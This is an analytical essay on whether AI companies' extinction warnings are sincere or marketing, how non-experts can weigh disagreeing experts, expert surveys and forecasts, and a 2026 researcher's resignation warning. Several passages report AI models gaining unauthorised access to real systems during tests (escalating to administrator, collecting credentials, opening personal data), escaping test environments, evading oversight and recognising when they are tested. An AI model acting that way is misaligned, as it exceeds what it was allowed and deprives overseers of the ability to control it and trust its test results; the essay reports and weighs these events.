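Some investors agree that alarm helps. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said of the publicity around the warnings, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", meaning the meetings at which a company courts investors before first selling shares to the public. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* explains the commercial logic. If AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments must buy more of it to defend themselves. Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He reads the warnings as a claim that the insiders' own work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment.

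A warning can serve an insider's interests without being a lie. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand, and that these men now seem to believe it themselves. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, accepts in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the risks may be real, but says the warnings advertise the technology anyway, "intentional or not".

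Serazio is probably right that warnings can serve as marketing, but that alone is no reason to doubt them. A firm that makes fire doors benefits from news of fires, even though the fires are real. Like any debunking argument, this one keeps a warning from being evidence of danger only if the company would have issued it whether or not the danger was real. Even then, the argument isn't evidence of safety.

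Ball's version of the objection is the hardest to answer, because if insiders have talked themselves into the belief, evidence that they are sincere does not rebut it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that most of their predictions have been wrong. That is a complaint about competence, which anyone could test by listing the predictions and scoring them.

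### What the marketing claim predicts

Many of the people with the most AI to sell have played down fears that it could cause extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large AI models, told The New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from the workings of a microwave oven. These men know how to sell things, and they evidently did not think that talk of extinction would help them sell AI.

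A defender of the marketing claim can reply that raising fears about AI helps a company that presents itself as the responsible one. In July 2026 a security expert dismissed Anthropic's warnings as pure hype, and *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) describes the company as presenting itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI and xAI. This narrower claim is more plausible, and it fits a firm whose founders left OpenAI. It explains the industry's warnings as a whole less well, because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also said that AI could cause human extinction, and Anthropic can hardly stand out by saying the same thing.

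Altman's public warnings also became milder as he had more to sell, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were marketing. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when his company had one of the most popular products in the world, he was saying that he did not think we would all go extinct. He may have used fear to attract the first money and staff, then dropped it when it became inconvenient. But if both the warning and its withdrawal count as marketing, no behaviour could contradict the theory.

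Whether a company keeps its promises is a better test of its sincerity than what it says, because keeping them costs money. If its warnings were only for show, it would keep issuing them and quietly drop any commitment that slowed it down. Anthropic's record partly fits that pattern. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, tied the development of stronger models to safety measures, and staff reportedly told one critic that it bound them "to a mast". According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the policy, it never committed Anthropic outright to a pause and from the start allowed changes if competitors did not follow. Anthropic then loosened the policy in stages, each at a higher valuation. After the revision of October 2024, SaferAI, which grades how developers handle risk, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

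A sincere company that feared its competitors might also have retreated from its promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share filing, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone and thinks the rest of the industry would have to join in. Still, the retreat means outsiders should no longer count the old promise as evidence of how worried the company is.

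Testimony suggests that insiders are not calmer in private, as they should be if their fear were an act. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that concern there increases with seniority, according to Nolan's report on the resignation. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Democracy Now!'s *Should U.N. Help Set Global AI Rules?* (2026) that there are many reasons to be cynical about AI chief executives but that he thinks their fear of losing control is sincere. His institute has warned of extinction for years, so he has an interest in the executives being taken seriously. Marcus is a better witness on this point because he rejects the forecast of doom but accepts Coxon's account of common thinking at both companies.

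Some people have also given up jobs or money to speak. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about its dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares, but he could not have known that when he decided. Coxon left Anthropic with unvested equity. A publicity stunt would not need its participants to give up their pay, so these cases are strong evidence that the warnings are not a coordinated one. They don't affect Ball's argument, because he never doubted that such people are sincere.

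### Warnings in a share prospectus

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the organisation share this concern, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The list of risks fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

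The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic's warning about extinction became more credible when it appeared in a prospectus. For years the company could talk about extinction without risk to itself, and the talk helped its brand. But investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them about something important.

But investors sue over disasters that a company failed to mention, and nobody sues because a listed disaster never happened. A careful lawyer would therefore include human extinction even if the directors thought it had one chance in a thousand. We also can't infer much about extinction from the list's length. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, far above Meta's 15,600, but the list from the quantum computing company Quantinuum runs to 50,400. Much of Anthropic's list covers things like its leases on computing equipment.

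The admissions about past events are much better evidence. Mills reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company also admitted that its models are getting better at evading oversight. These statements embarrass a business that sells reliable software, and investigators could expose them if they were false. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Under the reasoning in *Williamson*, that claim is no more credible for appearing alongside embarrassing admissions.

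The prospectus is also a sales document, so it is a direct test of whether Anthropic thinks fear sells, and the results are mixed. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers", and Ortutay notes that the company presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks. Both statements make the danger part of the pitch. But Mowshowitz found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. If its executives believed that talk of extinction raised the share price, they passed up their best opportunity to use it, though lawyers may have removed anything that seemed to boast about the technology's power.

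The warning did not put investors off. On 19 November Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The sale doesn't show that investors disbelieved the warning or were attracted by it. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If it did, her shares would be worthless, but so would the government bonds she might have bought instead, so she chooses whichever she expects to do better if people survive. We therefore can't infer from the share price what she thinks about extinction. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, told Axios that the question does not usually come up in meetings with investors, which also makes it hard to believe that the prospect of extinction attracts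 buyers.

### The interests of those who dismiss the danger

A chip maker loses orders if governments slow AI down. At a technology conference in October 2026, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip maker Cerebras, objected to warnings of AI doom and said people should hear more about benefits such as better cancer treatment. Mullick (2026) points out in *Cerebras CEO pushes back on AI doomsday fears* that Cerebras has a commercial interest in AI's continued development and counts OpenAI among its customers. Feldman would very likely have said this whether or not AI was dangerous, so his reassurance carries little weight on its own. His concession that the technology is powerful and needs reasonable regulation carries more weight, because he had less reason to make it. The same reasoning applies to Huang's remark about the microwave oven.

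Gebru and Ball have no chips to sell, and their criticism is unpopular in the industry, but they still have something at stake. Gebru runs a research institute that studies AI's current harms, and she and Ball both argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. That is a respectable reason to want people to ignore the extinction warnings, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are false.

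Anyone who discounts warnings because of the speaker's interests has to discount reassurances for the same reason. Suppose a listener starts with a 5% chance of disaster and decides that Amodei and Feldman would each have said the same thing whether or not the danger was real. Both statements then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and her estimate stays at 5%. If she applies the discount only to Amodei, and treats Feldman's reassurance as half as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, her estimate falls to about 2.6%. It has dropped by about half even though she has learned only that two executives defended their businesses.

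In September 2026 the British politician Darren Jones wrote to the UN secretary-general and others that opinions ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype" ahead of share sales. "Either way, governments must now step in," he wrote, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. His conclusion doesn't follow if the chance of disaster is negligible once the hype is set aside. If the chance is still a few per cent, he is right that governments don't need to determine anyone's motives before inspecting the systems.

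## What can a non-expert do when the experts disagree?

A listener who has allowed for everyone's interests may still face two well-informed people who contradict each other. One AI researcher says that a future system could escape human control and kill everyone, while another with similar experience calls this a fantasy. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) compares such a listener to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman suggests five things a novice can check about rival experts: the arguments each side offers, how many other experts agree, the experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

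### Checking experts on a danger nobody has seen

A novice can't check most of the premises in a technical argument, and the experts usually disagree about what those premises prove. The novice can still watch the debate. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that a quick, smooth answer may only mean that the speaker has practised debating.

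Watching the debate helps less when the danger has never occurred. If two engineers argue about a bridge, one can cite a similar bridge that fell, and the other must explain why this one is different. When two AI researchers argue about a system that doesn't exist yet, the worried one has no such case to cite and the unworried one can't test the system. Both can answer every objection with more theory, so neither visibly loses the argument.

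Goldman treats credentials as a kind of recorded agreement among experts. Established experts award a degree when a student has mastered the facts and methods they consider basic, so a degree can't be evidence of knowledge the examiners lack. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can build and test models, but not that they know how an unprecedented catastrophe would unfold, because no university has examined anyone on that.

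Goldman says that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice with no further evidence should trust the other. But in the AI debate both sides usually have something to gain. Goldman also describes biases that affect a whole discipline, as when researchers habitually overstate their findings to attract funding. Outsiders struggle to spot such a bias because the people best placed to point it out share it.

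Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows her expertise to people who know no astronomy. Nobody can build a record of correct predictions of human extinction, so a listener has to look at predictions of smaller, nearer events and hope that the skill carries over.

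The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has compared the accuracy of experts and "superforecasters", people who have proved unusually accurate in earlier contests. In 2022 it brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity, some of them experts on those threats and others superforecasters. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the shorter-term questions had known answers by mid-2025, and that the two groups had done about equally well on them. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer either group on AI. It is also a rough guide, because many of the questions were about other subjects, such as renewable energy and bioweapons,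 according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* expresses doubt that checks like Goldman's can reliably lead a novice from doubt to a better justified judgement. That seems largely right for a danger without precedent. But a novice who finds that the checks favour neither side has still learned that both should be taken seriously, and should not simply pick the more comfortable opinion.

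### Experts outside their field

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can judge whether trustworthy scientists agree. She ranks speakers by expertise, from lay people, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers in the field and its recognised leaders. She then looks for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, faked data or misleading quotation, and of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or repeating a claim without answering its critics. Finally, she checks whether the people who pass these tests agree.

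Anderson's example is global warming, on which experts overwhelmingly agree. Her tests can also rule out some people in the AI debate, such as a commentator who keeps repeating a refuted claim. But researchers who pass all of them still disagree about the risk of catastrophe, and it isn't clear which field's experts should rank highest. Machine learning, computer security and the study of past technologies are all plausible candidates.

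Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples, in a 2019 paper of that name, is Linus Pauling, a Nobel prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment. Trespassers may lack the other field's evidence, or the skill to interpret it, and often know too little to notice. Ballantyne recommends that they become much less confident. He also points out that many questions belong to several fields. Judging whether AI could kill everyone, for example, requires knowing how models learn and how well governments and armies would respond. Almost everyone who gives an answer is trespassing somewhere, so a listener does better to ask each expert about the part they know.

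*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) suggests how large the gaps in experts' knowledge are. Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) replied. He asked how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

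People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research.

His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry may also lead people to read about safety. Most of the ten or so safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. And knowing a field's vocabulary doesn't make its conclusions true. Astrologers, for example, know more astrological terms than astronomers do.

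Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology. None clearly changed respondents' opinions, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of whether ignorance causes scepticism. The most worried respondents had gaps in their knowledge too, and knew slightly less than the others about machine learning.

### Why counting experts does not settle it

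In the earlier example, one engineer's warning had a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised the chance of danger from 5% to 13.6%. If three engineers independently reach the same conclusion, the listener multiplies the odds by 3 three times. Odds of 1 to 19 become 27 to 19, so the chance of danger is about 59%.

If the second and third engineers only repeat the first, it stays at 13.6%. Goldman gives the proof. After the first warning, the second multiplies the odds by this ratio:

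chance that the second engineer warns, given the first warning and a real danger ÷ chance that the second engineer warns, given the first warning and no danger

A second engineer's warning adds evidence only if she had some chance of catching the first engineer's mistake. She might have run her own experiment, for example, or looked hard for flaws in his reasoning and found none. If she blindly follows him, her chance of warning once he has warned is 100% whether or not the danger is real. The ratio of those two chances is 1, so her warning adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if she follows him only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not the danger is real.

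Most real cases fall in between. Suppose each later engineer would back the earlier warnings 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Each endorsement then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 1.5.

| The second and third engineers | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Work independently | 27 | 59% |
| Partly rely on earlier warnings | 6.75 | 26% |
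| Repeat the first engineer | 3 | 13.6% |

Experts' opinions can be linked even when no one is copying. People who studied under the same professors may share a mistaken assumption, and people at the same company may all rely on one faulty test. This limits how much the Anthropic colleagues who publicly backed Coxon strengthen his warning, just as it limits how much several executives from one firm strengthen a reassurance that one of them has already given. A novice can ask what each expert examined personally and whether any of them expected a different result.

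A minority can outweigh a majority for the same reason. Suppose three engineers warn independently, while ten others give reassurance based entirely on one safety assessment. If that assessment divides the odds by 3, the combined ratio falls from 27 to 9, and the chance of danger is about 32%. If the ten had each made an independent assessment of the same quality, the chance would fall to about 0.002%. Goldman gives the example of creationists, whom he would not trust over evolutionary biologists even if there were more of them, because he thinks they depend more heavily on their leaders.

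People also choose jobs partly based on what they already believe. Imagine 1,000 new AI researchers, of whom 200 already fear a catastrophe. Half of the worried ones take jobs in AI safety, as do 5% of the others, and the rest build products. The two groups then disagree sharply before anyone has done any research. On the safety teams, 100 of the 140 members (71%) are worried, compared with 100 of the 860 builders (12%).

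Field's results fit this pattern, though they can't prove that selection caused it. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff averaged 3.57 when asked whether people overstate the catastrophic risks, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Changes of mind are more informative than these averages. If many people joined safety teams unworried and became worried through their work, or joined worried and became reassured, a listener would learn something about what people find in that work. Even then, their new colleagues might have influenced them more than any new evidence did.

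### Should disagreeing experts meet in the middle?

Philosophers have asked what experts themselves should do when they disagree with a peer, meaning someone equally qualified. In a 2007 paper, David Christensen imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. He works out in his head that each owes $43, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident. He can't dismiss her answer just because it differs from his, since that would assume his own was right. In another paper that year, Adam Elga argues that we should give a peer's opinion as much weight as our own. Such views are called conciliatory.

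Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still counts. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of an accident, but one engineer says 60% and another says 80%. If they compromise at 70%, both are still badly wrong. In a 2005 paper, Kelly argued that whoever assessed the evidence correctly could keep their view. By 2010 he had accepted that a peer's disagreement is itself evidence, to be weighed with the rest. He also accepted that when many people reach the same answer independently, their agreement can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

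Elga's rule gives less guidance in broad disputes than it seems to. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions, so neither has reason to regard the other as a peer. AI researchers who disagree about catastrophe often disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether it will have goals of its own and how governments will react, so each can conclude that the other has poor judgement on the whole subject.

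Two honest experts can go on disagreeing if their starting probabilities are far apart. Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people must have equal estimates if they start with the same probabilities and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. However, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice.

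Christensen's and Kelly's theories have much the same implications for a novice. Even if Kelly is right that one expert can reasonably stand firm, a novice can't tell which one has read the evidence correctly. The novice should therefore give weight to both, adjusting for each expert's independence, relevant knowledge and past accuracy. Deciding how much to trust each expert before learning their conclusions also helps the novice avoid finding fault with whoever gave the unwelcome answer. If one expert has seen test results that the other hasn't, they are not peers on that point, and the novice can ask whether the results change the other expert's mind.

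### What surveys of AI experts found

Surveys show how widely AI experts disagree, but they can't measure the danger directly. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains, nobody has past cases or a standard method for calculating "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. People also mean different things by "doom", from extinction to the collapse of civilisation. Moti Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* raises a more general doubt, citing evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more accurate than novices' and that experts are prone to much the same biases.

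For years the best-known figures came from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was higher, at about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

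The wording made a large difference. Another group of respondents gave a median estimate of 10% for the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI. This is inconsistent with the lower first figure, because an outcome must be at least as likely as any one way it could happen. Answers about timing varied even more with the wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116.

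Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. A possible bias in who replied is harder to dismiss than the organisers' connections. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, but only 15% of the researchers contacted replied. The share of all those contacted who hold that view could therefore range from 6%, if none of the people who didn't reply hold it, to 91%, if they all do. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't show where in that range the true share lies.

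Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has put new questions to the same people every month or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The 277 experts who answered the second round included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The "median expert" is therefore usually not someone who builds AI. This mix broadens the panel's range of knowledge but makes its figures a poor guide to what technical insiders think.

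The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel made these estimates between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for two possible futures. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

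| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 5%, because killing a tenth of humanity falls far short of extinction, while a permanent loss of human power might kill nobody. But they show how much the risk depends on speed. Someone who gives the rapid future a 20% chance and the slow one 80% should put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%, while someone with the opposite expectations should put it at 8.4%. So two experts who agree on how dangerous each future would be can still give overall estimates that differ by more than a factor of two.

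The panel's record on speed is a reason to give the rapid future more weight. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

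In one earlier round, panellists guessed what share of the panel would later choose each description of AI in 2030. The institute at first worded its report as if these guesses were the chances of each future, then corrected the text after readers objected. The two can be very different, because a panellist who expects rapid progress might still predict that few colleagues will recognise it.

Experts may also seem to disagree because one says what could happen and another says what probably will. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, you might say one in six, because you know of only one. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six. The difference is due entirely to not knowing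 what is on those three sides, and a single probability hides it. "AI could kill us all" and "it probably won't" are likewise compatible, although headlines present them as opposing views.

Governments have also asked experts to write a joint assessment. More than 100 contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The February 2026 edition judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. But the systems were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision, and models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which makes good test results less reassuring. The contributors disagreed about how likely a loss of control was.

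The report is useful to a novice because people who disagree about the future accepted its description of the present. But joint authorship may also encourage caution, as critics of the climate panel's reports have argued, and the report's February verdict covers only systems that existed in early 2026. That verdict needs checking against newer systems because the unauthorised intrusions described in Anthropic's prospectus, though far short of a permanent loss of control, came from capable models acting outside their test environments.

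### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Both groups read background material, debated online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

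According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the debate was not what had changed their forecasts. Scholars in other fields also rarely abandon their theories after working with an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those surveyed reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

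The institute chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so they do not represent AI experts in general. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, while the institute recruited the worried experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism community. Readers can therefore learn little about the field from the size of the gap, but the reasons for it are informative.

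The worried group and the sceptics largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years (40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics). But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

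These differences reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. They also had more trust in arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

How people divide a risk into steps can affect their estimate more than the evidence for any one step. If extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five things to go right, each with a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 97%. A reader noted in a comment below the institute's summary that the worried group's first point was that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics left this out of their account of the group's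 position. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but the sceptics may have missed the worried group's central argument.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would change their minds if they happened by 2030. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said that a real demonstration would move them more than theory, and years without one would reassure the worried group. Yet the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Both groups also thought they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That is sensible, but it means a listener should not count group members who change their minds together as independent witnesses.

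Events may persuade people more than argument does. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040 by about twice as much as the experts did, and the two groups ended up with nearly the same forecasts. The forecasts were about AI's importance, not its danger, but the change suggests that people who aren't persuaded by theory will respond to progress they can see.

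A novice who gives the two groups equal weight still has to decide how to combine 0.12% and 20%. The simple average, about 10%, is the right figure if one group has the correct probability and the novice has no idea which. If both groups are reading the same evidence imperfectly, it can make more sense to take the geometric mean of their odds, by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives a probability of about 1.7%.

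Whether the difference matters depends on which precaution the novice is considering. Assuming again that action averts the danger, the earlier rule for false alarms and misses makes precautions worthwhile at 10% if a missed danger is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1.7% if it is more than about 58 times as bad. When the danger is extinction, a few months of safety tests are easily worthwhile at either probability. But someone who thinks extinction would be 20 times as bad as giving up advanced AI forever would support a permanent ban at 10% and oppose it at 1.7%.

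## How were AI researchers' warnings received in 2026?

Jacob Coxon drew more attention than any AI researcher who had raised an alarm before him, though some of them were more senior. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI a year later, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". That July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

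*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the reach of these warnings. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's passed 100 million within days, although he was saying much the same thing. Lichtenberg thinks the timing explains much of the difference. By September 2026, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll disagreed that building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented the industry had a reason to share Coxon's post. However, the poll measured opposition to data centres, so it can't show whether the public trusts AI researchers more than executives.

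Lichtenberg also describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim starts to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views a warning gets is almost no evidence about the danger, and no reason to believe Coxon more than Sharma.

### What Coxon said

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had spent about three years in AI research, most of it at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal reported his resignation on 8 September 2026, and within 20 minutes he had posted his reasons on X.

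"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of his two employers. He said they were racing towards self-improving AI, and predicted systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He wanted countries to prevent a global race, if necessary by temporarily banning improvements in what models can do.

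Stanciuc (2026) sets out Coxon's reasoning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon argued that the two companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure around it, though he did not accuse either of faking it. He said researchers see the hazards and carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop, and he believed that private companies should not make such a decision alone. Listeners could assess most of this argument themselves, and needed to trust Coxon mainly about what researchers see and believe.

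Events that summer had made the warning easier to believe. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring. Coxon told Axios that models also recognise when people are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

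Coxon gave up money by leaving when he did. Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left two months short of that. He could have collected the shares and published the same post in November, so the timing is good evidence that he was sincere. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly been at their companies for years and presumably kept their stock.

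Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI. The Daily Wire suggested that his resignation might therefore be a marketing stunt, because frightening claims make AI look powerful. But Coxon was asking governments to stop companies like OpenAI from improving their products. His warnings would raise the value of his shares only if they impressed investors and governments ignored his advice.

### Colleagues who agreed

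Employers often attack whistleblowers, but Anthropic did not publicly attack Coxon. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Coxon's former colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead research teams at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Another former colleague, the safety researcher Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote, in a personal capacity, that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

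Some endorsements are weaker evidence for the forecast than others. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". He had named similar odds in 2023, so he would probably have given the same answer at any time in the previous three years. Hamiel (2026) points out in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* that Hubinger used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That institute has long warned of extinction, so Hubinger may well have been worried before he saw anything at Anthropic.

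Paul Christiano's warning is more informative because he seems to have changed his mind. He formerly headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and wrote that most people could die. He attributed the change to recent progress in AI, which other experts can examine.

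Christiano was also about to take a post at OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The Next Web reported that he would join the board, while Semafor reported that he would join the safety team. Either post gives him a reason to want people to think safety work matters, but it hardly explains why he would abandon a more comfortable view.

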